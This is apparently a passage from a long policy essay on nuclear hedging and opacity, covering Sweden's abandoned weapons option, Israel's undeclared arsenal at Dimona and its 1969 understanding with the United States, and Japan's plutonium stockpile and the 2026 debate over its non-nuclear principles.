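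Jonter's own conclusion falls between the two. Against Larsson, he points out that parliament never banned every preparation for a weapon, and that its defence committee could read the secret papers, though most members of parliament never learned what was in them. He also thinks Eklund wrote the 1953 study because Sweden had very few reactor experts. The later record supports Jonter on the civilian program. Delays in that program pushed the expected date of the first weapon from 1966 to 1972, which the armed forces would hardly have accepted if they had been in charge.

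Jonter disagrees with Forssberg and argues that FOA broke the 1960 directive on a few occasions, most clearly with the plutonium reports it had ordered from AE. He considers two defences: that FOA may have been acting on behalf of the Supreme Commander, and that the directive may have banned research aimed at producing such information but not the information itself. He replies that a limit so easily avoided would have had little point, and he suspects that the government adopted the term "protection research" to escape criticism. By 2019 he was calling it, for practical purposes, "a cover". Anders Fröman, a former FOA researcher who helped declassify the files, disagreed with Jonter's analysis of the protection research.

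Protection research was a cover for some of the work, but the arrangement was less deliberate and more restrictive than that word suggests. Ministers turned down requests for design money in 1960 and 1966. FOA used only about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in all its years of research, and Forssberg found that it was not weapons-grade, though Larsson had claimed it was. The ministers responsible for defence almost certainly knew about the work, so the label did more to hide it from voters and from a parliament that might have voted no. Jonter infers that this was why the government let the directive lapse instead of asking parliament for wider powers.

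The arrangement also allowed Swedish officials to answer foreigners honestly while leaving open whether Sweden would build nuclear weapons. In January 1963 Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked Jan Rydberg, a chemist who had worked on FOA's plutonium research, whether Sweden planned to produce them. Rydberg said that Sweden had no weapons program, but that protection research was generating knowledge that would be useful if it decided to have one. As far as the archives show, this was accurate, and Sweden had not secretly decided to build weapons.

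### Why Sweden gave up the option

The plan depended on civilian reactors that could also serve the military, but these did not work out. The first candidate, at Ågesta outside Stockholm, started up in 1963. The Supreme Commander's staff had calculated that it could yield 18 to 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for two devices, if its operators changed the fuel twice as often as usual. But much of its heavy water was American, and using that for weapons would have violated a 1956 agreement with the United States. The reactor also lacked equipment to change fuel while running. Jonter's 2019 article describes Ågesta as built to produce weapons-grade plutonium, which is hard to reconcile with his more detailed study of the civilian program.

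The second reactor, at Marviken, was larger and was designed to be refuelled while running. By the early 1960s, however, its planners were leaning towards enriched uranium, which they expected to bring American inspection. Its builders abandoned Marviken in 1970, before it had ever run, because of safety problems and because reactors cooled with ordinary water had become cheaper.

The low price of American uranium made Sweden's civilian nuclear program less useful for weapons, without requiring Sweden to renounce nuclear weapons. After the United States cut its price, a Swedish investigation in 1959 estimated that domestic uranium would cost 70 percent more. Buyers of American enriched uranium had to promise not to use it for weapons. In 1960 the US National Security Council decided to try to stop Sweden from acquiring nuclear weapons. Seaborg denied that the low price had a political purpose.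 Jonter left the question open in 2001 but later described the price as a measure against proliferation.

Support at home was also falling. In polls that Jonter cites, the share of Swedes in favour of nuclear weapons dropped from 40 percent in 1957 to 17 percent in 1965. The armed services began to worry about what a bomb would cost them. The air force feared for its new fighter aircraft, and the others feared that the air force would get most of the money. Many officers also came to believe that the American nuclear umbrella covered Sweden, although there is no evidence that Washington ever told them so.

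Erlander had begun to have doubts by 1957. In 1961 he told his foreign minister that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable. The Wilson Center's *The Key to Nuclear Restraint*, a notice for a talk on Jonter's 2016 book of the same name, says Sweden's leaders nearly chose the bomb in the 1960s. That may be true of the military command, but by then the prime minister was turning against it. Because Sweden had put off deciding, he could change his mind without having to reverse a decision.

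Postponing the decision became more expensive, however, once the civilian program stopped supplying what a weapon would need. By 1965 the option required a separate military reactor, and commanders wanted 50 million kronor to stockpile raw materials and prepare construction. The government refused to fund such preparations in the 1966 budget. FOA had asked for 6 million kronor and got 3 million, for other research. Jonter treats this as the practical end of the plans, two years before Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968. The treaty therefore seems to have confirmed the choice more than caused it, though Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, includes stronger international norms against proliferation among the reasons. Sweden ratified the treaty in 1970, and by 1972 FOA had shut down its plutonium laboratory.

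### How close Sweden had come

Estimates of how long Sweden would have needed in 1965 to build a nuclear weapon differ widely. Larsson put it at six months. Jonter thinks Sweden could probably have made its first device within two years. A memorandum that the Supreme Commander approved that year gave five and a half years from decision to production.

The military figure was for a plan to build 100 weapons, so a single crude device might have come sooner, but two years still looks optimistic. Sweden had no reprocessing plant, and in 1961 the Supreme Commander's staff had expected one to take four years to build. Sweden also didn't have enough heavy water free of foreign inspection. Its understanding of weapons was much further ahead than its supply of plutonium, roughly as one would expect of a state that had put its effort into research and kept postponing the plants.

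Sweden kept that understanding after the program ended. Starting in 1968, FOA moved people and equipment from weapons work into materials research, while research into the effects of nuclear weapons continued on a smaller scale. Some FOA specialists had already begun using their knowledge of how a bomb works to advise the Swedish disarmament delegation in Geneva.

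## How does Israel keep possession undeclared?

With foreign help, Israel secretly obtained the reprocessing plant and heavy water that Sweden's plans had lacked. It assembled its first nuclear devices in 1967 but has never acknowledged doing so. Because Israel, unlike a hedger, has built nuclear devices, its ambiguity lasts only as long as no official confirms what nearly everyone believes. Maintaining this silence has required steady effort in Israel and cooperation from the United States.

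Much of the known history comes from Avner Cohen, who wrote *Israel and the Bomb* (1998) and *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010). He and William Burr have edited collections of declassified American documents for the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. Many of Israel's records are still closed, so historians know more about what American officials believed than about what Israeli leaders decided.

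### Dimona and its suppliers

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, began to explore a nuclear program in 1955 and gave the job to Shimon Peres, the director general of the defence ministry. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) describes how Peres set out to buy as complete a package as he could from abroad. Ernst David Bergmann, the head of Israel's atomic energy commission, preferred self-reliance, but he also looked for help. In 1956 he asked the United States about a 10-megawatt heavy-water reactor. American officials wanted strict safeguards because such a reactor could produce plutonium, and Israel dropped the request.

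France was more willing, and in the autumn of 1956 it agreed to sell Israel a small research reactor. Israel, France and Britain then attacked Egypt in the Suez campaign, and the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against all three. France became more determined to have its own bomb and more prepared to help Israel get one. In October 1957 Peres signed an agreement for a much larger reactor, similar to one that France used to make plutonium at Marcoule. The agreement also included a six-storey underground plant for separating the plutonium. According to *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025), very few of the people who knew about the reactor knew about this plant.

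Construction began in early 1958 near Dimona, in the Negev desert. Norway bought back 20 tons of heavy water it had sold to Britain and resold it to Israel, and the shipment went straight from Britain. Israel promised to use the heavy water peacefully and accepted an inspection clause. The United States supplied a small research reactor at Soreq, which Israeli planners also saw as camouflage for Dimona. Cohen and Burr think Israel wanted to hide the project mainly from the United States, which was the government most likely to make France stop helping.

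The cover stories were less carefully planned. In 1960 the American ambassador, Ogden Reid, flew near the site in a helicopter and asked about the construction. Addy Cohen, an Israeli treasury official, told him it was a textile plant. That December Cohen told American diplomats that this "was our story at the time", but in 2015 he recalled making it up on the spot. Other officials described the site as a centre for metallurgical research, a weather station or part of a new university. One told an American aid official that it was a military installation and suggested asking the military attaché.

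In November 1960 an official of the French atomic energy commission told his American counterpart that France was not helping Israel build a nuclear power reactor. This was literally true, because Dimona was not meant to generate electricity. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* treats the denial as a deliberate attempt to mislead. Cohen and Burr later allowed that the official may not have known about the deal, since France kept it secret even within the commission.

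### The late discovery

The earliest known American report of the Dimona reactor dates from August 1960. An employee of the company that had installed the Soreq reactor passed on what an Israeli oil executive had told him, and the embassy in Tel Aviv reported it to Washington. Washington gave its follow-up questions only routine priority.

Much better evidence came from Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, who visited Israel that November as a guest of its atomic energy commission. He noticed that Israel was training far more nuclear specialists than its declared plans required. At one research institute, someone mentioned that staff expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium, which dismayed Gomberg's guide. Military attachés had meanwhile photographed the reactor's dome.

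On 8 December 1960, American intelligence agencies formally concluded that making plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose" of the Dimona site. Two weeks later, Ben-Gurion told parliament that the reactor was "exclusively for peaceful purposes". Few senior American officials believed him, but the State Department publicly welcomed his assurance. One of its officials, G. Lewis Jones, wrote privately that "the Israelis have inexcusably duped us", even as he tried to calm colleagues at other agencies. Eisenhower had only weeks left in office and wanted to get inspectors into Dimona through quiet diplomacy. The United States was therefore already keeping its suspicions from the public nine years before it agreed to do so.

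The intelligence agencies also investigated why they had been so slow. Their post-mortem of 31 January 1961 blamed the handling of information more than a lack of it. In April 1958 Bergmann had told an American diplomat that Israel planned an "experimental" reactor, and analysts assumed he meant Soreq. In June 1959 a Norwegian official told the US Atomic Energy Commission about the heavy-water sale, but the record of that conversation did not reach senior officials until December 1960. Another report that year mentioned the Negev site, but analysts discounted it because other information in it was plainly false, as the National Security Archive notes. The investigators thought the agencies could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year earlier.

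This explanation may be incomplete, because the post-mortem leaves out the photographs taken by U-2 spy planes. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic centre, later said that pictures from 1958 showed a probable nuclear site, and that Eisenhower saw them and did not react. If so, part of the delay was the president's choice. Cohen and Burr leave the question open. They also argue that discovery a year or two earlier might have ended the project, because Washington could have pressed France and Norway when work on Dimona had barely begun.

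### What the visitors missed

American scientists made eight visits to Dimona between 1961 and 1969, seven of them after President Kennedy forced Israel in 1963 to accept regular visits. Before each one, the staff spent weeks making the site look like a research and training centre, and the underground plant stayed hidden. Cohen and Burr compare what the visitors reported in three crucial years with what Israel was doing.

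| Year | Israel's progress | The American team's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Had finished the underground separation plant | "No near term possibility" of a weapons program |
| 1966 | Was producing weapons-grade plutonium | No evidence of weapons work |
| 1967 | Assembled two or three devices, about a month after the visit | No reprocessing plant at Dimona, finished or under construction |

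The visitors looked for sensible things, such as radioactive waste and signs of unusually frequent fuel changes. In 1965 Dimona's director told them the spent fuel would probably go back to France. In fact, Israel was reprocessing the reactor's fuel every six months. The 1966 team considered deception and acknowledged a "bare possibility" that the reactor had produced about 3 kilograms of plutonium since the previous visit.

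A more specific warning came in February 1967, when Israeli sources told the American embassy that Israel had finished or was about to finish a separation plant at Dimona, and that it was six to eight weeks from a bomb. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) reports that State Department analysts found some of this plausible and wanted the next visitors to look into it. It is not known whether the team that visited in April had heard of the warning. In its preliminary report, the team flatly denied that there was such a plant. As war with Egypt approached, Israel assembled its devices and planned to set one off as a demonstration if its survival was at stake. This did not become public until 2017.

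A secret American report of 2 December 1960 correctly stated that the project included a separation plant, but until the late 1960s every later estimate that historians have seen treated the plant as something Israel had yet to decide on. These estimates in effect described Israel as a hedger, which may have been partly right. E-International Relations' *Israel's Posture of Nuclear Ambiguity*, which draws on work by the Israeli scholar Yair Evron, describes a small meeting in 1962 at which Israel's leaders chose to keep building the option without crossing the threshold. If that account is accurate, Israel was hedging for some of these years, and the Americans underestimated how quickly it could act on a decision because they thought it still had to build a plant that it already had.

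### The understanding of 1969

From 1965 Israel repeatedly promised that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, asked Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what this meant while they were negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets. Rabin said that a state introduced nuclear weapons by testing them or officially acknowledging them, while Warnke thought that possessing the components was enough. They never settled the point, and each government kept its own interpretation in the letters that completed the sale (Burr and Cohen, 2014).

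After Richard Nixon became president two months later, the Pentagon wanted to threaten to withhold the jets. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, warned that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy" with it. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, partly agreed but doubted that anything would stop the program. He also thought a secret arsenal would disturb the region less than an open one, and wrote on a draft memorandum that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage, which left his diplomats with nothing to bargain with.

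Nixon and Golda Meir, then Israel's prime minister, met alone on 26 September 1969. Neither country's archives contain a known record of their conversation, so historians infer its content from what followed. Under the likely terms set out in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), Meir promised that Israel would not test a weapon, declare one or otherwise make its program visible, and the United States stopped pressing Israel about it.

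Rabin soon assured Washington that Israel would not become a nuclear power. Kissinger valued the assurance because the administration could then say, for the record, that it had Israel's word. In February 1970 Rabin told him that Israel did not intend to sign the NPT. The White House also ended the visits to Dimona. During the last one, in July 1969, the Israelis had restricted the team too much for it to make a full examination, and its members complained that their own government would not support "a real 'inspection' effort". Nobody told lower-level officials that the visits had ended, and in June 1970 one was still trying to arrange the next.

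Staying out of the NPT made Israel's opacity easier to maintain. Israel never promised to forgo nuclear weapons, so possessing them breaks no treaty obligation. Iran ratified the treaty and therefore has to explain its enrichment. *Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity*, a historical essay, gives this difference in treaty status as one reason Israel has attracted less scrutiny.

### How the arrangement works today

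Israeli leaders still repeat the promise not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons. TRT World's *Israel should declare its nukes* quotes an exchange in which a CNN interviewer asked Benjamin Netanyahu whether Israel had them, and he repeated the promise. When the interviewer objected that this was not an answer, Netanyahu replied, "It's as good an answer as you're going to get." On Rabin's definition, the promise remains true however many weapons Israel has. Libnanews' *Israeli nuclear* points out that the promise also doesn't rule out using them first in a war.

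In Israel, the military censor can block reports on nuclear matters, and journalists usually attribute anything they write about the arsenal to foreign sources. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs and details of the site to the *Sunday Times* in London. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison, according to a CNN report reworked by the Iranian news agency ABNA24. His disclosures told the world much more about the program, but they did not end Israel's opacity. Other governments did not have to respond to his account, but a statement by an Israeli prime minister would be much harder to ignore.

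Israel has also never acknowledged a nuclear test. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the ocean between Africa and Antarctica that looked like a nuclear explosion. Dilawar reports in *The Progressive* that American intelligence believed Israel had carried out a test with South African help, but that a panel appointed by President Carter rejected this conclusion. The dispute allowed both governments to leave the arrangement as it was.

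The United States has kept its side of the understanding for more than fifty years. By 1975 American intelligence was convinced that Israel had the bomb, but the State Department would not say so when a congressman asked, partly because officials feared that a leaked statement "would have the effect of fact". *Trump signed letter declining to press Israel on nuclear question* (Wilner, 2018) relays a report in *The New Yorker* that four successive presidents, from Clinton to Trump, signed letters promising not to press Israel to give up its program. The letters referred only to Israel's "deterrent" capabilities.

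Officials have sometimes come close to admitting the weapons exist. In 2006 Ehud Olmert, then prime minister, included Israel in a list of nuclear-armed countries. In June 2026 Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, told a congressional hearing that most of the world thinks Israel has nuclear weapons, but that Israel has never acknowledged having them.

Outsiders are much less certain about the size of the arsenal. The usual estimate is about 90 warheads. *’Israel’s’ Secret 90-Warhead Nuclear Arsenal Revealed*, from the Hezbollah outlet Al-Ahed News, attributes this figure to Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists. They also found new construction at Dimona and think Israel could deliver the weapons by aircraft, missile and probably submarine. Many others cite SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, but its nuclear tables summarise the federation's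 published work, so the figure's wide circulation is weaker confirmation than it seems. Colin Powell, a former US Secretary of State, wrote of 200 weapons in a private email that later leaked. Outsiders also don't know how quickly Israel could use its weapons, or what would lead it to do so.

### Should Israel end it?

Defenders of opacity argue that it gives Israel a deterrent without forcing its neighbours to respond. E-International Relations applies this mainly to Egypt. Arab leaders almost certainly know about the weapons, but they can tolerate them without looking weak to their own people because Israel does not declare them. Egypt chose not to build a bomb and has campaigned instead for Israel to join the NPT. Opacity also reduced American pressure and international criticism.

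The argument is plausible, but it is hard to know how much opacity contributed to Egypt's restraint, because Egypt had other reasons to doubt that a bomb was worthwhile. Iraq, Libya and Syria all tried to get one even though Israel had declared nothing.

It is also doubtful whether an undeclared arsenal deters attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, six years after it had assembled its first devices. When the war was going badly, members of the Israeli government discussed a nuclear demonstration but rejected it. *Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity* suggests that the Egyptian army did not advance far beyond the Suez Canal because its troops would have moved out of range of their own air defences. This is a simpler explanation than fear of Israel's weapons, which some people have suggested. Still, openness might not have prevented the war. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in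 1982, although Britain had openly possessed nuclear weapons for thirty years.

A stronger objection is that ambiguity is undemocratic. Haaretz's *Time for Israel to Drop Nuclear Ambiguity* complains that Israelis have never known how their country runs its nuclear affairs, because nearly everything about them is classified. Voters cannot properly debate how many weapons Israel should have, who may order their use, or how long Dimona's old reactor should keep running.

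In May 2026 Joaquin Castro and 29 other House Democrats made a similar complaint about their own government in a letter to Rubio. The Libertarian Institute's *Will Congress Expose Israel’s 60-Year Nuclear Secret?* (2026) quotes their objection that Washington "officially refuses to acknowledge" Israel's nuclear program while fighting alongside Israel against Iran. They asked where Israel produces fissile material and whether it had told Washington what would lead it to use nuclear weapons. Castro told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he might accept some answers in a classified setting but would insist on a public one about whether the program exists.

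Other critics want disclosure to strengthen deterrence. An article from the BESA Center (June 2026), an Israeli research institute, called for prompt but gradual steps from ambiguity to "selective nuclear disclosure". It argued that Israel needs more explicit nuclear deterrence against Iran, which does not yet have nuclear weapons, and against armed groups.

This case is weaker than it appears because Israel's enemies already believe it has the bomb, so they would learn little if Israel confirmed it. To change their calculations, Israel would have to disclose something about when it would use its weapons. Even then, a threat to use them against a militia or a non-nuclear state would be hard to believe.

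Disclosure might give Israel more room to bargain. Cohen argues in *The Worst-Kept Secret* that Ben-Gurion's evasions in 1960 made it much harder for Israel ever to trade its nuclear program for other security benefits, since a government can hardly bargain with something it does not admit to having. But Israel could not undo disclosure. Once it had officially confirmed the weapons, Egypt and other neighbours would have to decide how to respond, and the United States could no longer keep its side of the 1969 understanding by staying silent.

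## How does Japan stay close to a weapon under full inspection?

Japan's position is nearly the reverse of Israel's. Japan has no nuclear weapons and publishes its plutonium holdings to the kilogram, so outsiders know most of what they want to know about its capability. They disagree about why Japan keeps so much plutonium and whether a future government might use it in weapons.

### The plutonium

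Japan owned about 44.4 tons of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Only 9.9 tons was in Japan. The rest was in Britain (21.7 tons) and France (12.8 tons), where Japanese power companies had sent spent fuel for reprocessing. Japan plans to bring this overseas plutonium back as mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium that some ordinary power reactors can use.

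The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms, so Japan has more than 1,200 significant quantities on its own soil. The whole 44.4 tons equals about 5,500, but a Japanese government that needed plutonium quickly could not count on the share held by Britain and France.

The domestic stock would need some work before use in a weapon. About 7 tons of it is MOX powder and similar material, and most of the rest is in finished fuel. Chemists would have to separate the plutonium from the uranium, and metalworkers would then shape it into bomb components. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes this takes one to three weeks.

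The plutonium is also a poor grade for weapons. Two-thirds of it is the fissile isotopes plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, and most of the rest is plutonium-240, which Sweden's weapons researchers had wanted to keep to 2 percent. Plutonium-240 gives off neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early, which makes a reliable bomb harder to design, but not impossible. The United States says that in 1962 it successfully tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium.

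Changes in Japan's plutonium stock can be misleading. The amount in the country rose by 1.3 tons during 2025, although Japan separated no plutonium that year, because a power company brought MOX fuel back from France for two reactors at Takahama. Counting only plutonium on Japanese soil would make this import of reactor fuel look like a step toward a bomb.

Japan has promised not to hold plutonium without a specific purpose, and in 2018 its Atomic Energy Commission said it would reduce the stock. Some of the stated purposes are unconvincing. The state's nuclear research agency, JAEA, holds 3.6 tons and has no plans to use any of it before April 2029, according to its own forecast (JAEA, 2026). The agency has assigned this plutonium to Joyo, an experimental reactor that would use about 0.1 tons a year, so the supply would last about 36 years. Joyo last ran in 2007, and in April 2026 the agency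 postponed its restart for a second time (Jiji Press, *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again*).

Nine countries agreed in the 1990s to report their civilian plutonium under common guidelines. Four of them, Japan, Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, have no nuclear weapons. At the end of 2024, Japan held tons of separated plutonium at home, while the other three had almost none.

### Reprocessing, enrichment and rockets

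Japan intends to separate much more plutonium at Rokkasho, in northern Japan's Aomori prefecture. Construction of the reprocessing plant began in 1993 and was meant to take four years. Tests with spent fuel between 2006 and 2008 revealed problems in turning the waste into glass, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rokkasho redux* (2024). Safety rules became stricter after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, announced its 27th postponement in 2024. One reason was its unfinished analysis of how the ground would behave in an earthquake, according to *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts.

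The current deadline for completing the reprocessing plant is the end of March 2027. Aomori's governor says completion "will definitely be delayed" again, while the government insists the date stands, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026).

Under the operator's plan of January 2026, Rokkasho would separate its first 0.6 tons of plutonium by March 2028 and reach 3.2 tons a year in the financial year that starts in April 2030. A neighbouring plant would not produce its first MOX fuel until that same financial year (IPFM, *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho*, 2026). Even on schedule, plutonium would therefore build up at Rokkasho for at least two years before anyone there could make it into fuel, which would make it harder for the government to keep its promise to reduce the stock.

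Rokkasho also has a centrifuge plant that enriches uranium for power reactors. Its planned capacity is 1.5 million SWU a year, though it has been running at a small fraction of that. Even a twentieth of the planned capacity would be 75,000 SWU a year, about fourteen times the work needed to make one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium. Inspectors would probably notice if the operators tried to enrich to weapon grade.

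For delivery, Japan has decades of experience with space launchers. Its M-V rocket, retired in 2006, and the newer Epsilon both burn solid fuel. Armed forces prefer solid fuel for missiles because they can keep it loaded and ready. A space launcher still isn't a ballistic missile, because a missile's warhead has to survive re-entry and land near its target. This helps explain why the internal Japanese study, which assumed a warhead on a missile, produced a much longer estimate than outsiders did.

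### What inspectors can see

Japan has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful use during 2025, the stronger of the two assurances it can give.

Accounting for plutonium in powder or liquid form is never exact. In 2025, the measured amount at Japan's reprocessing plants was 3.2 kilograms below the recorded amount, although the plants were not reprocessing anything. The Cabinet Office says such differences can come from measurement errors or from powder sticking to equipment. At a throughput of 3.2 tons a year, a 1 percent error would be 32 kilograms, or four significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring.

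Still, it is hard to see why Japan would secretly divert plutonium a few kilograms at a time when it already has far more than a first arsenal would need. A government that had decided to build a bomb could withdraw from the NPT and use the declared stock openly, or seize it without withdrawing first.

Breakout time is therefore a poor warning sign for Japan. Because the plutonium already exists, breakout time has been a matter of weeks for decades. Weaponization would take longer, but it falls outside the inspectors' routine mandate. There is no public evidence that anyone in Japan is working on weaponization. Levite and Dalton's estimate that Japan could have weapons within months is a judgement about its industry more than about any known preparations.

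### What officials wrote down

In December 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Satō told parliament that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or permit their introduction into the country. These became the Three Non-Nuclear Principles. Satō privately favoured a Japanese bomb, and he later dismissed the principles as "nonsense". Two months after announcing them, he made them part of a broader policy that also relied on the American nuclear deterrent. Japan would keep to the principles as long as the rest of the policy guaranteed its security.

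Satō's government had also commissioned a secret study from a group of academics, who finished it in two parts in 1968 and 1970. They thought Japan could make a few plutonium bombs but advised against it because the country's crowded cities would be extremely vulnerable in a nuclear war, a weapons program would isolate it, and American protection was good enough. The public learned of the study in 1994.

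A Foreign Ministry planning paper of September 1969 is the strongest documentary evidence that Japan hedged deliberately. It recommended that Japan do without nuclear weapons for the time being but, whether or not Japan joined the NPT, always keep the economic and technical potential to make them and let nobody interfere with this. That is close to a definition of nuclear hedging, as is the Swedish military plan of 1962. But no published record shows that the cabinet adopted the paper or that anyone chose a reactor or a reprocessing plant because of it.

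The Defense Agency studied the question again in 1995, when North Korea's program was causing concern and the NPT was due to expire unless its members extended it. According to later press reports, the agency's officials concluded that a Japanese bomb would damage the American alliance and alarm the neighbours, and that it would make little sense even if the alliance broke down. Two secret studies in a generation suggest that officials still considered the question open, although both studies concluded that Japan should not build a weapon.

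Japanese politicians have spoken openly about both the legality of nuclear weapons and the country's ability to build them. Prime minister Nobusuke Kishi said in 1957 that the constitution did not forbid nuclear weapons, and Shinzo Abe repeated the point in 2002 as deputy chief cabinet secretary. The same year, Ichirō Ozawa, an opposition leader, said that Japan could produce thousands of warheads from the plutonium at its power plants.

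Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister, went further in 2011, when Japan was debating whether to close its reactors after Fukushima. He said that Japan didn't need nuclear weapons but should keep its reactors, partly because they would allow it to build a warhead fairly quickly. He called this a tacit deterrent. Ishiba was in opposition at the time, so his remark is evidence of what one senior politician saw in the nuclear industry, not of why earlier governments built it. In 2012 parliament added "national security" to the aims of the basic law on atomic energy, which still restricts nuclear work to peaceful purposes. The government denied that the phrase had any military meaning.

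### Hedge or by-product?

In *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (2013), Richard Samuels and James Schoff treat this history as a strategy in which Japan has relied on American protection while keeping the means to replace it. Narang calls this insurance hedging. Samuels and Schoff reject the choice between a nation with a "nuclear allergy" and one on the verge of breaking out, and they expect Japan's future course to depend heavily on how far it trusts the United States. The strategy would also help explain why Japan took six years to ratify the NPT after signing it in 1970.

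Jacques Hymans doubts that Japan could change its nuclear policy quickly. In *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011), he argues that too many people and institutions can block a change, including ministries, power companies and the governors of prefectures with nuclear plants. As their number grows, any large change becomes less likely, whether towards a bomb or away from plutonium.

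Rokkasho illustrates the second half of this argument. Aomori agreed to take spent fuel from the rest of Japan on the understanding that the operator would reprocess it, and under a 1998 agreement the prefecture can demand its removal if the project fails. The power companies have few other places to put it. IPFM's *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023) points out that their own cooling pools have limited space and that Rokkasho's 3,000-ton pool is almost full. If Aomori sent the fuel back, some reactors might have to shut down. Cancelling the plant would therefore cause problems even for people who have no use for plutonium.

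Delay also puts little pressure on the operator. The power companies pay a reprocessing fee every year whether or not the plant runs, and the Bulletin notes that their customers bear the cost. Energy politics can therefore explain, without reference to weapons, why Japan neither finishes Rokkasho nor gives it up.

Hymans's account cannot explain the 1969 paper, but it doesn't need to, because power companies may have built the capability for their own reasons while some diplomats and defence officials were glad to have it. The two accounts also answer partly different questions. Samuels and Schoff explain why Japan values the option, while Hymans explains how hard it would be to use. If Hymans is right, the option is worth less as insurance, because a government that had lost American protection might spend longer getting agreement at home than its engineers would need to make a bomb.

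Hymans's argument is less convincing for an emergency of that kind. The veto players he describes have obstructed a civilian industry that depends for decades on sites, permits and customers. A first bomb would need only a few kilograms of plutonium, which Japan already has. A prime minister who believed the country's survival was at stake might override the governors and regulators, though public opposition would be harder to ignore.

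The most useful evidence would come from decisions where energy policy and a weapons option favor different choices. In 2014 Japan agreed to send the United States several hundred kilograms of plutonium from a research facility at Tokai, and it completed the shipment in 2016. Much of this plutonium was weapon-grade, which made it more useful to a bomb designer than a larger amount of the power companies' plutonium. A government that wanted to preserve the quickest route to a weapon would have had good reason to keep it. But the United States had asked for it, and an insurance hedger also has to stay on good terms with its protector, so the transfer does not rule out hedging.

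Records of defence officials fighting to save reprocessing after the power companies had lost interest would support the view that Japan is hedging deliberately. Evidence of work on warhead design would support it more strongly. The energy explanation would be more plausible if Japan found somewhere else to store its spent fuel and then gave up reprocessing with little protest from the security ministries. Rokkasho's delays are weak evidence either way, because Japan already has 1,200 significant quantities of plutonium and would not need to hurry even if it were hedging.

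On the public evidence, Japan's capability looks mostly like a by-product of its energy policy, although some officials have wanted to preserve that capability. This is closer to the "hedging by default" that Bowen and Moran saw in Iran than to a deliberate plan.

### The debate of 2025 and 2026

On 18 December 2025 an unnamed official in the prime minister's office suggested to reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons of its own. The government replied that its policy had not changed. Since then the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has considered a change to the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, but the change concerns American weapons rather than Japanese ones.

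| Principle | Whose weapons it covers | Position under the NPT | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No possession | Japan's | Forbidden | The government plans to keep it |
| No production | Japan's | Forbidden | The government plans to keep it |
| No introduction | American weapons brought into Japan | Allowed, on the American reading, if the United States keeps control of them | The government is considering an exception for emergencies |

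Parliament endorsed the principles in a resolution in 1971 but never made them law. A cabinet can therefore reinterpret them without passing legislation.

Takaichi had separated the principles in the same way in a 2024 book, before taking office. She wrote that Japan should keep its bans on possessing and producing nuclear weapons. But she thought a strict ban on introducing them might be unrealistic for a country that expects the United States to defend it with nuclear weapons, and could become an obstacle in an extreme crisis. *81 Years after the Hiroshima and Nagasaki Disaster*, in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, summarises the passage.

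As prime minister, Takaichi has been more guarded. In Hiroshima on 6 August 2026, she said her government "firmly maintains as a policy direction" all three non-nuclear principles, but she would not comment on a possible review, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Vows to Maintain 3 Nonnuclear Principles*. Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026) reports that on 14 October she told parliament there was "still room for discussion" about how to word them.

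The wording matters because Japan is revising its three main security documents, which set its overall security strategy, defence goals and military spending plans. In the current strategy, from 2022, the government promises to keep observing the principles. By November 2026, its leading option was to keep all three principles and add that the United States could bring nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency, according to Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026).

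This would be a smaller change than it sounds. In March 2010 the foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, told parliament that Japan's security might depend on letting an American ship with nuclear weapons make a temporary port call. He said the government of the day would have to decide, stake its political future on the decision and explain it to the public. *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026), also from Xinhua, traces the proposed exception to this answer.

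The government had not released the documents by 2 December 2026. It aimed to adopt them in mid-December, according to *Outline of the Three Security Documents* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata. Several participants at a meeting of the governing Liberal Democratic Party on 1 December were wary of the exception, according to China News Service's *Japan's Push to Revise Its Security Documents Draws Criticism* (2026).

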